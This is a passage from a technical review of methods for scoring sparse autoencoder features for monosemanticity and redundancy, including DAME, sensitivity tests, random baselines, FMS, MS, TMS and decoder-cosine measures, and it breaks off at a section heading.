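Zhang and Wang propose a different test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). A feature's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation. They rank an SAE's features by average dominance and sample 20 from each quarter of the ranking, so the most dominant features get their own score, which was slightly lower than the rest.

For each feature, an explaining model receives the 20 sequences with the highest activations, with the most active token marked but no activation values. It must write a one-sentence explanation of at most 15 words. The remaining sequences supply three groups: the 20 strongest, the next 20, and the 20 weakest, some of which may not activate the feature at all. Each question presents one example from each group, and a judge given only the explanation ranks the three by activation. The feature's score is the share of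 its 20 questions on which the judge gets the whole order right. Three examples can be ordered in six ways, so guessing gives about 17%.

Every question contains a strong, a middling and a weak example, so the task is the same for rare and common features. The judge also has to predict differences in strength, which yes-or-no tests don't measure. Zhang and Wang checked this with 80 synthetic features whose activation rules they had set. Each feature fired strongly on one kind of text, moderately on another and not at all on a third. They wrote a correct explanation for each feature and a second version that swapped the strong and moderate cases, then compared how different methods scored the two. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A method in which the judge predicts activations sorted into fixed bins did so for 67, and methods based on whether the feature fires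 did so for at most 22.

The low figure for the fire-or-not methods is unsurprising, because both explanations predict that the feature fires on the same inputs. The experiment is good evidence that ranking captures how strongly a feature fires, but it provides little evidence about second meanings, since even the wrong explanation had the right trigger.

DAME could detect the Los Angeles meaning in Zhang and Wang's example if the explaining model was shown only Socrates passages and a Los Angeles passage then appeared among the strong examples, because the judge would rank that passage too low. But under the settings Zhang and Wang describe as typical, DAME scans 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens and drops every feature that fires in fewer than 80 of them. A feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens would fire two or three times in that much text, so DAME would never score it. For a feature that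 fires in several hundred sequences, a second meaning in the middle of its activation range could fall outside all the groups.

The word limit is meant to stop the explaining model from listing several meanings, but an explanation can list two in only six words, as in "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles". The model also tended to exceed the limit. In a check on 28 SAEs, explanations averaged 23 words when the instruction allowed 15. Raising the limit to 60 words increased the average score only from 57% to 60%. Zhang and Wang accept that a good score shows only that an explanation predicts the feature better than chance, and that it doesn't measure how many meanings the feature has.

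An intermediate score doesn't show that a feature is polysemantic either. Average scores ranged from about 57% to 72% across the SAE designs that Zhang and Wang tested. A judge who always recognises the weak example but can't separate the other two will get half the questions right. Even with a perfect description of the concept, the judge might not be able to tell those two apart, because the strong and middling groups are next to each other in the ranking and their activations may differ very little.

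### Testing sensitivity without an explanation

The explaining model only sees text on which the feature fires, so its explanation can't show that a feature for requests to do harm, for example, doesn't fire on half of all such requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such gaps with new text. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature and have it write ten new ones of the same kind. The score is the share of the new passages on which the feature fires. They leave out the written explanation because a vague one would produce unsuitable passages, which would unfairly lower the feature's score when it didn't fire on them.

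They applied the test to a dictionary with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and compared the results with an automated interpretability score. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Across all tested features, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24.

Some of these low scores could be due to chance, because each feature was tested on just ten passages. If the passages were independent, a feature that fires on 70% of suitable text would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less about once in 600 tries, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the 23.

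The failures could also come from unsuitable passages, so Tian and colleagues had human raters compare a feature's activating passages with a new one, without revealing where the new one came from. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, the raters judged 79% "indistinguishable" from the activating ones, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. So most of the failures were on text that looked right to people, although the feature may depend on a detail they don't notice.

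The results cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues sampled. To be included, a feature had to activate on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of those passages had to still activate it when cut to about 20 tokens. Rare features and those that depend on longer context are therefore mostly missing, so the true share of interpretable features with low sensitivity could be higher or lower than 6%.

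A feature with low sensitivity can still have a single meaning, but a researcher who wants to use a feature to detect a concept needs a sensitivity test as well as an explanation test.

### Random networks and frozen dictionaries

Researchers often take a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned. One way to check this is to train and score SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. In one copy they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. The third was the model before training. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing.

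In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. To check that the test could give low scores, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Scores then fell close to chance. This suggests that the randomised versions scored highly because a random network still treats two occurrences of a word alike, which an SAE can use to find features for particular words.

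The features themselves support this. The randomised models have features that fire on "trainers", "papers" and "small", for example. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. In the randomised models, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to score worse. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

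These findings seem to contradict the shuffled-weights experiment of Bricken and colleagues, in which, according to Heap and colleagues, explanation scores did separate the trained model from the shuffled one. Model size may explain the difference. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, with the gap between trained and randomised models narrowing as the models grew. The two studies agree on what features in a random network are like. Features in the shuffled model, apart from the single-token ones, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find explanations for them that made much sense.

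Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature fires. For each of 200 features per SAE, a language model wrote a description from up to 15 strongly activating passages, and a second model used the description to distinguish 50 activating passages from 50 non-activating ones.

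The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, strikingly close to the fully trained one's 0.90, but calling it "random" understates how much it could learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each decoder direction turn by up to 37°, and the encoder, which decides when a feature fires, was free to learn anything. Freezing the encoder is a stricter control, and the test did detect a difference there. Only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot for a dictionary whose encoder directions are random.

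An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the directions that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variance in the vectors. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

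A high explanation score shows that the explanation predicts the feature on text like the test sample. A feature that fires only on "trainers" correctly gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing, so the random-network results don't show that the scores are wrong about individual features. To show that the SAE has found something the model learned, a researcher also has to compare the score with that of a random baseline, as both Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues recommend.

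## Scoring a feature from concept labels or from the likeness of its inputs

Explanation tests partly measure how well a language model writes and applies an explanation. Other scores don't use explanations. Some measure how well a feature's activations match concept labels that people have already given the inputs. Others need no labels and measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to each other. Their inventors present all of these scores as measures of monosemanticity, but they measure different properties. Only one of the four main scores reliably falls when a dictionary contains two features for the same concept.

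### Predicting a labelled concept

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, divide labelled texts into those with a concept and those without it, then train a decision tree to tell the two groups apart from feature activations. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 12 is above 0.3, and its opening question uses the feature that best separates the groups. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) combines three measurements:

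FMS = a₀ × (L + G) / 2

L = 2(a₀ − a₁)

G = 1 − average of (c_i − a₀)

Here a₀ is the accuracy of the best feature on its own, a₁ is the accuracy of the best feature left after deleting it, and c_i is the accuracy of a tree that can use i features. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so L runs from 0 to 1. A high L means no other single feature can replace the best one, and a high G means other features add little accuracy.

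Härle and colleagues used three sets of text: toxic and non-toxic passages, lines of Shakespeare with modern equivalents, and documents labeled for 24 kinds of personal information. For a public SAE trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, a₀ averaged 0.75. Deleting the best feature lowered accuracy by only five points, so L was 0.10. Further features raised accuracy by 21 points on average, so G was 0.79. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.75 × 0.89/2, or about 0.33, and averaging the scores for the three sets gives 0.34.

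Härle and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs, which averaged 0.27, and SAEs that used the labels to assign each concept its own feature, which averaged 0.52. An ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of one assigned feature, and more than 750 for usernames, telephone numbers and IP addresses. But these dictionaries were unusually dense, with 2,048 of their 24,576 features active on each token, so a concept can be spread across more features. The public SAE scored higher on Shakespeare (0.37) and toxicity (0.42), but not on personal information (0.24).

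Low scores are also misleading. If nothing in a dictionary predicts the concept, a₀ is 0.5 and L is 0, but G is 1 because extra features don't help either. The score is then 0.25, almost the same as the ordinary SAEs' 0.27, although the best feature in those SAEs was right 70% of the time. Reading the three measurements separately is therefore better than relying on the total.

A dictionary can have a low L without containing duplicates. In one of the dictionaries trained with labels, the third-best feature for Shakespearean style fired on words such as "shall", and the second-best feature for toxicity fired only on swear words. Both features predict their labels reasonably well but represent narrower concepts than the labels do.

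FMS mainly measures whether a concept is concentrated in one feature. It also does little to detect whether that feature has a second meaning. For example, a feature that fired on all Shakespeare and all Korean text could get a perfect score on the Shakespeare test, because that test contains no Korean.

### How far activations differ between concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare the units of a language model with the features of SAEs trained on it. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 units or features with the highest average activation. They measured overlap by dividing the number that appeared on every list by the number that appeared on at least one. With four parts of speech as the concepts, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B was about 38% for the model's units and 18% for an SAE with about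 16,000 features. It was lower still for an SAE with about 65,000 features. The order was the same on all five datasets.

This overlap is a rough measure. It excludes a feature shared by three of the fourteen categories in DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries. It would also count a feature for formal writing as shared if that feature was strongly active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as it might be, even though it has one meaning.

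Overlap also ignores how strongly a unit responds to each concept, so Fereidouni and colleagues added a separability score. For each of k concepts, they estimate the distribution f_i of the unit's activations on inputs with that concept. They also form the mixture M, which is the average of the k distributions. The score is a rescaled Jensen–Shannon distance:

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(f_i)] / log₂ k )

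H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, the mixture is no more spread out than its parts, and D is 0. If the distributions don't overlap at all, D is 1. Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept, and then average over all the units in a layer. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

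| Units | L0 | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16k SAE | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 16k SAE | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 65k SAE | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| 65k SAE | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |

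Every SAE scored higher than the base model on every dataset, as did an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Fereidouni and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to greater width, but their main comparison is between a 65k SAE with an L0 of 93 and a 16k SAE with an L0 of 116, so the wider dictionary is also sparser. The less sparse 65k SAE, with an L0 of 197, beat the same 16k SAE on only two of the five datasets. Sparsity therefore seems to matter at least as much as width over this range.

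Part of the gain from sparsity may come from the rule that a unit active for only one concept scores 1. A feature that fires on a single news article meets this rule automatically. With four equally common topics, a feature that fires on two random articles has a one in four chance of scoring 1. Features that rarely fire can therefore raise the average score without representing any of the topics.

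The most serious weakness is that a feature can respond to every concept and still get a perfect score. Suppose a feature's activation is always between 1 and 2 on sports news, 3 and 4 on business, 5 and 6 on world news, and 7 and 8 on science. The four distributions don't overlap, so D is 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that clearly separate responses may still count as monosemantic. An engineer could work out the topic from the activation, but an alarm that goes off whenever this feature is active would go off for all four topics.

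Fereidouni and colleagues' own data contain a milder case. Feature 5997 in a 65k SAE separates the news topics well. On a business story about Microsoft and Dell supplying software to the US Air Force, its activation stayed within the business range but moved towards the science and technology range. The same happened with five other stories that mixed topics, and they describe the pattern as polysemantic. The score can also be too low. A feature that fires on quotation marks might do so equally on all topics and score near 0, even though it has a single clear meaning, because that meaning isn't among the labels.

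To test whether separability is useful, Fereidouni and colleagues weakened activations associated with one concept and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on that concept than on the others. Across models, SAEs and datasets, this difference correlated with the separability score at 0.77 when they weakened activations selectively and at 0.66 when they set the chosen units to zero. Base models have low values on both measures and SAEs mostly higher ones, so some of the correlation may only reflect the difference between the two groups.

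### How alike the activating images are

Labels limit a test to the concepts that someone has thought to label. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid them by measuring whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. They mainly studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A separate image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the similarity s_nm of images n and m is the cosine similarity of their vectors. With a_n as the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the MonoSemanticity score (MS) is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

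MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

A pair counts heavily only if both images activate the feature strongly. Features that score near 0.9 fire on, for example, close-up photographs of koalas.

To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most strongly activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The study had 1,000 questions, 71 participants and three answers per question. The majority answer matched MS in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than guessing, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. This is direct evidence that MS tracks visible likeness, but only among the images that activate a unit most strongly, where a second meaning is least likely to show.

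MS doesn't distinguish a feature that mixes concepts from a feature for one concept with varied instances. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on koalas and hockey games, and 80% of the images are of koalas. If images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9 and images of different kinds have a similarity of 0, then 68% of pairs are of the same kind and the score is about 0.61. A feature for a single, more varied concept gets the same score if its images have an average similarity of 0.61. A feature for the colour red would probably score lower than either, because an encoder that represents objects will place red cars far from red apples.

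The best feature's score rises with the SAE's width. In the last layer of CLIP, it was 0.57 for a standard SAE as wide as the layer and 1.00 for one 64 times as wide. But a maximum tends to rise with the number of features, and a feature that fires on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. According to the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the average score for the same SAEs was 0.12 at the smallest width, peaked at 0.19, and fell to 0.13 at the largest.

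CLIP's original neurons all scored about 0.01, probably because each neuron's rescaled activation is middling on almost every image. The weighted average then covers nearly all pairs of images, so the score is close to the similarity of two random images. Even a neuron that responded especially strongly to parrots would score about the same as the rest. The large gap between neurons and SAE features therefore comes partly from how rarely the features fire.

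### The effect of the image encoder

The similarity of two random images depends on the encoder. Some encoders produce vectors that point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated images have high similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP and 0.33 for BLIP2, which both handle images and text, and 0.07 for DINOv3, which learns from images alone. MS scores were also highest with CLIP as the encoder, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3.

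The preprint by Pach and colleagues provides an even clearer case, because only the encoder changes. The same CLIP neurons had an average MS of 0.01 when the encoder was DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, and 0.48 when it was a smaller CLIP model. An MS of 0.5 could therefore indicate a coherent feature with one encoder and no coherence with the other.

Much of the difference disappears after a simple correction: subtracting the score of the original neurons, which approximates the similarity of random images, and dividing by the largest possible gain. For a dictionary four times as wide as CLIP's last layer, trained with the Matryoshka variant, the average MS was 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP before correction, and 0.22 and 0.27 after it. The encoder also has little effect on which of two features scores higher. In the user study, MS agreed with people about equally often with either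 encoder. Encoder bias is therefore a serious problem for comparing scores between studies, but a smaller one for ranking features within a study.

### How many active features the inputs share

Filus and Pokuciński's own score drops the external encoder and represents each image by the SAE features that are active on it. A feature counts as active if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. The overlap between two images is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. A feature's Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) is the average overlap across pairs of images on which it is active. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose 1977 model of similarity allows one weight for features that only the first object has and another for features that only the second has. Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1, which reduces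 the formula to the overlap ratio above, known as the Jaccard index.

Take a feature for wings that is active on three photographs:

| Photograph | Active features |
|---|---|
| A | wings, beak, feathers, sky |
| B | wings, beak, feathers, branch |
| C | wings, metal, sky |

A and B share three features out of five, an overlap of 0.60. A and C share two out of five, or 0.40. B and C share only one out of six ("wings"), or 0.17. The feature's TMS is the average of these overlaps, 0.39.

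Photograph C presumably shows an aeroplane. Replacing it with another photograph of a bird on a branch, with the same active features as B, would make the three overlaps 0.60, 0.60 and 1 and raise the score to 0.73, even though the feature stands for wings in both cases. TMS therefore rewards context that recurs alongside a concept. Filus and Pokuciński intend this, reasoning that a feature for bird wings will often fire together with features for beaks and feathers, while a feature with several meanings will fire with a more varied set of features. This reasoning suits photographs of natural objects, but TMS penalises features for concepts that appear in many settings, such as a colour or a shape, and favours a feature with two meanings if both occur in the same kind of scene.

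Duplicate features can also raise a feature's score without any change to the feature itself. Suppose the dictionary contains an exact copy of the wings feature, so that every photograph in the table gains a second "wings" entry. The overlaps become 4/6, 3/6 and 2/7, and the average rises from 0.39 to 0.48. In a TopK dictionary, the copy would have to displace another active feature, but the score would still rise if the photographs didn't share the displaced features.

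Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking how much a feature's activating images vary in the original model's representation, to guard against misleading co-activation. This would help with a feature whose images look unrelated, but it can't detect a copy of another feature, because both fire on the same images and so have the same variance.

Sparsity also affects the score. Two images on which a feature is active always share at least that feature. If each image has ten active features and the two share no others, the overlap is 1/19, or 0.05. With 64 active features each, it is 1/127, or 0.008. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores in TopK dictionaries with ten active features than in those with more, and this minimum overlap may explain some of the difference. Their averages also leave out features that never pass the activation threshold on the test images, which left only 630 of 11,264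 features in one BLIP2 dictionary.

TMS and MS agree well in some dictionaries and poorly in others. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of the three models and computed the rank correlation between the two scores across the features of each SAE. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Where the scores disagree, TMS is sometimes more convincing. One DINOv3 feature that fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had a TMS of 0.05, but its MS of about 0.3 was higher than that of a less mixed feature.

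Filus and Pokuciński also trained a classifier on each SAE's activations and deleted the feature most relevant to a given class. The resulting loss of accuracy correlated with the SAE's average TMS at 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The correlations with MS were 0.88, 0.72 and 0.82, so the correlation with TMS was stronger only for CLIP, the model with the most crowded vectors. Sparser dictionaries tended to have both higher scores and larger losses of accuracy, which could account for much of the correlation with either score.

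### Words with several senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests features on words with several senses, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, as when "space" means a gap in each. In the other half the senses differ, as when "space" means a gap in one sentence and outer space in the other. For each sentence, the test identifies the feature with the highest activation on the word. A pair counts as correct if this feature is the same in both sentences when the senses match, or different when they don't.

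Unlike TMS and MS, this test penalises an SAE for using different features for the same sense as well as for using one feature for two senses. Both penalties are necessary, because an SAE with random activations distinguished different senses as well as any SAE could. Its strongest feature was nearly always different from one input to the next.

The score also depends on the summary measure. An SAE whose strongest feature never changed would get every same-sense pair right and every different-sense pair wrong. Its accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing, but its F1 score would be 0.67. Minegishi and colleagues found that SAEs with the ordinary ReLU had higher F1 scores than those with TopK or JumpReLU, a variant that sets activations below a threshold to zero. They conclude that designs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction don't necessarily have better features.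 That may be right, but F1 scores alone don't show whether the strongest feature in a ReLU SAE distinguishes senses better or just changes less often.

Accuracy rose with dictionary width up to about 64 times the width of the layer in the small language model GPT-2, then levelled off. This is compatible with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that a wider GPT-2 dictionary had almost the same share of sense-blind features, because Ait Hou and Hwa counted all the features active on a word, while Minegishi and colleagues looked only at the strongest. The test's main weakness, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge, is that it relies on the strongest feature. That feature may respond to something other than the word's meaning, such as its grammatical role, and a feature that does distinguish the senses may be less active.

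### Which definition each score tracks

The scores differ in what stands in for a concept and in how they respond to redundancy:

| Score | Closest definition | What stands in for a concept | Effect of adding an exact copy of a good feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMS | Specificity and sensitivity, with the concept confined to one feature | A label | Falls |
| Separability score | None exactly; different activation levels for different concepts | A set of labels | None |
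| MS | Firing on one concept only | Likeness according to an image encoder | None |
| TMS | Firing on one concept only | Overlap between sets of active features | None or a rise |
| Polysemous-word test | Firing on one sense of a word | Sense labels for pairs of sentences | None, if ties always go to the same copy |

None of the five scores directly measures whether a feature has one effect on the model. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that a unit has to meet only two criteria to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single variable that plays a causal role in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By that standard, the scores provide evidence of monosemanticity but don't establish it, and experiments in which researchers delete or weaken features provide more direct evidence.

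An exact copy of a good feature scores as well as the original on every per-feature score in the table. With FMS, adding the copy lowers both scores. A perfect feature has a₀, L and G all equal to 1, and adding a copy reduces L to 0 and the score to 0.5. With MS or the separability score, a dictionary of 1,000 copies of one excellent feature would have an excellent average.

Pach and colleagues therefore checked for repetition separately. In the preprint, they compared the 16 most strongly activating images for every pair of features in a dictionary of 12,288. Only 20 of about 75 million pairs had an overlap above 0.5, again measured as shared images divided by all images in either set. This rules out large numbers of near-exact copies in that dictionary, but not two features for the same concept. The training images include hundreds of photographs of many kinds of object, so two parrot features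 could have different top 16 images.

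## When two features stand for one concept

A feature is redundant when another feature in the same dictionary stands for the same concept, so whether it is redundant depends on what else the dictionary contains.

Monosemanticity therefore belongs to single features and redundancy to pairs, and every combination of the two is possible:

| | Unique | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One feature fires on Arabic script, and no other feature does | Six features each fire on Arabic script and on nothing else |
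| Mixed | One feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and no other feature fires on either | Two features both fire on Korean text and on academic citations |

Trained dictionaries could still show a link between the two properties, but neither implies the other.

Mixed features can also be partly redundant. If one feature fires on Korean text and citations, and another fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, they are redundant only for Korean text. Redundancy, like monosemanticity, depends on the list of concepts.

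### The one-to-one ideal

Zhang and Wang combine the two properties in a description of the ideal dictionary, which has five criteria:

- Each feature stands for one concept (monosemanticity).
- Each concept has only one feature (non-redundancy).
- Every concept has a feature (completeness, or full coverage).
- No feature goes unused (no dead features).
- Few features are active on any one input (sparsity).

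The first four amount to a one-to-one match between features and concepts, which is possible only if the dictionary has exactly as many features as there are concepts. With 4,096 features and 5,000 concepts, a dictionary must either leave out at least 904 concepts or give some features more than one. With 4,096 features and 3,000 concepts, at least 1,096 monosemantic features must be unused or repeat others. Zhang and Wang accept that the right number is hard to establish for a real model.

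Sparsity is a separate requirement. A dictionary could match concepts perfectly and still use thousands of features on a single input, which is more than anyone could read.

Real dictionaries seem to be far from this ideal. In a study of tokens grouped by opening letters, Zhang and colleagues matched each concept to a feature that covered most of it, then matched that feature back to a concept. Only 0.3% of the concepts were matched back to themselves. But a concept without its own feature may still be recoverable from a combination of features. For 13 of 15 categories of images and reviews, the best match in a ReLU dictionary came from requiring several features to fire at once. A dictionary can therefore be useful without matching concepts one to one, although it is harder to interpret.

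### Four signs of redundancy

Researchers can't observe directly which concept a feature stands for, so they rely on indirect signs that two features, i and j, stand for the same one:

| Sign | Measure |
|---|---|
| Similar decoder directions | cos(d_i, d_j) = d_i · d_j / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖) |
| Firing on the same inputs | Jaccard overlap: tokens on which both fire, divided by tokens on which at least one fires |
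| Similar explanations | Cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two explanations |
| Similar effects on the output | Cosine similarity between the changes that the two features make to the model's output scores |

For the second sign, researchers can also use the correlation between the two features' activations, which takes their strength into account.

Scoring a whole dictionary for redundancy requires a threshold and a way of counting. Zhang and Wang describe the standard redundancy rate as the share of all feature pairs whose decoder cosine reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.7. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) instead uses the share of features whose cosine with their nearest neighbour exceeds 0.9. These two methods can give very different numbers. If each feature in a dictionary of 4,096 had one exact copy in it and no other close neighbour, the second measure would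 be 100%, but the first would be only 0.024%, because only 2,048 of the more than eight million pairs would reach the threshold.

The signs can also disagree about the same pair. Zhang and Wang compared the firing patterns of pairs with similar decoder directions and pairs with dissimilar ones. They chose the dissimilar pairs to have similar numbers of firings:

| Firing pattern | Definition | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine below 0.3 |
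|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Each feature shares at least 80% of its firings with the other | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Nested | One feature shares at least 80% of its firings, the other at most 60% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Separate | Jaccard overlap of at most 0.1, and each feature shares at most 20% of its firings | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | Any other pattern | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Fewer than a third of the pairs with similar decoders fire on mostly the same inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says duplicate features tend to fire together and suggests using this as supporting evidence. In the table, firing together is much more common among pairs with similar decoders, but a search that required it would miss most of those pairs. The two signs coincide more often in some dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) matched features between GPT-2 dictionaries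 with 768 and 1,536 features and found that decoder cosine correlated highly with activation similarity at the values that mattered for matching.

Two features can have a high decoder cosine because they mix concepts, even if they aren't duplicates. In toy models with known concepts, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that the average absolute cosine between features was lowest when L0 was correct. With the wrong L0, features absorbed parts of several correlated concepts, which made their directions overlap.

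Redundancy may also arise when a concept varies continuously, such as the angle of an edge in an image. Several features might each cover a small range of angles, and features for neighbouring ranges would have similar directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such close neighbours in real dictionaries. Most dictionaries had no large group of features with nearly identical neighbours, although some had 10 to 100 features with a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.97. Close neighbours were more common in dictionaries for the image classifier Inception v1.

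Features with a low cosine can still be closely related. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that features that fire very often tend to form pairs with opposite decoder directions. Each pair reconstructs a single direction in the model's activations, with one feature covering the positive side and the other the negative. Their cosine is close to −1, so a test for values above 0.7 misses them.

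### Comparing effects on the output

Effects on the output are the hardest of the four signs to measure. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, remove one active feature from the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. For feature j in context c, the effect is:

Δ_j(c) = output scores without feature j − output scores with feature j

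Both sets of scores come from the SAE's reconstruction, so the difference doesn't include the reconstruction error. Removing the feature always changes the reconstruction along the same decoder direction, but later layers process that change differently in different contexts. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Hoang and colleagues found that few features had a consistent effect on the output. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt may raise the score of a different word each time.

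Two features can therefore have similar effects on one set of prompts and different effects on another, so a fair comparison has to use the same prompts for both. This is hard to do by removing features that fire separately, because few or no prompts activate both. The alternative is to add each feature's decoder direction to the model's activations.

Removing a single feature can also hint at redundancy without any comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that if the concept still appears in the model's responses after the removal, redundant features may be expressing it.

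### Why Zhang and Wang compare decoders

Zhang and Wang compare decoder directions mainly because training discourages features from sharing an encoder direction and constant. Suppose two features do share them, and have decoder directions d₁ and d₂. They always fire together with the same activation a, and they add a(d₁ + d₂) to the reconstruction. A single feature that wrote d₁ + d₂ would produce the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature, so the sparsity penalty favours merging them.

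Suppose two features have the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs. Merging them into a single feature that fires on all those inputs would give the same reconstruction, with the same number of active features on each input. The merge wouldn't reduce the loss, so repeated decoder directions can persist.

The argument about encoders has an exception under an L1 penalty. If two features both have activation a, and their decoder directions have length 1 and a cosine of c, the penalty is proportional to 2a for the two features and to a√(2 + 2c) for the merged one. Merging reduces the penalty by 29% when the directions are perpendicular, but not at all when they are identical. An L1 penalty therefore doesn't discourage exact copies, but TopK does, because each copy takes one of the k available places.

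Training may also fail to find a merge that would reduce the loss. Almost 30% of the pairs with similar decoders fire on mostly the same inputs, so many apparent duplicates remain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several possible causes, including weak sparsity pressure and training that settles on a solution with duplicates when a better one exists.

Zhang and Wang also argue that encoder directions depend more on the need for features to fire rarely than on what the features mean. Activation vectors cluster around an average direction, and a feature whose encoder pointed in that direction would fire on almost everything. They found that encoder directions are typically at 88–93° to the average direction. This is weak evidence, because decoder directions are also at 90–94° to the average direction, and most random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space are within about 4° of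 perpendicular to any given direction.

Comparing decoders also assumes that a feature's meaning is defined by its output. Someone who defines it by the inputs that activate the feature should instead measure how much the two features' firing overlaps.

### How well decoder cosine predicts similar explanations

To check their measure, Zhang and Wang compared 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs, using explanations written by a language model. The cosine similarity of two features' decoder vectors had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the similarity of their explanations. The correlation was positive within 130 of the 136 SAEs.

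The relationship is consistent but loose. Squaring the correlation gives 0.18, so the ranking of pairs by decoder cosine accounts for only about 18% of the variation in their ranking by explanation similarity. If the two measures roughly follow a joint normal distribution, then for two pairs of features chosen at random, the pair with the higher decoder cosine would also have the more similar explanations about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

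Zhang and Wang consider decoder cosine a defensible proxy because the average similarity of explanations rises steadily with it. This trend supports using cosine to compare large groups of pairs, but it is too weak to show that a particular pair is redundant.

Some of the mismatch may come from vague or wrong explanations. Explanations also describe the text that makes a feature fire, so two features that write the same thing in different contexts should get different explanations. A perfect correlation would therefore be surprising even if every explanation were accurate.

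### Feature sharding

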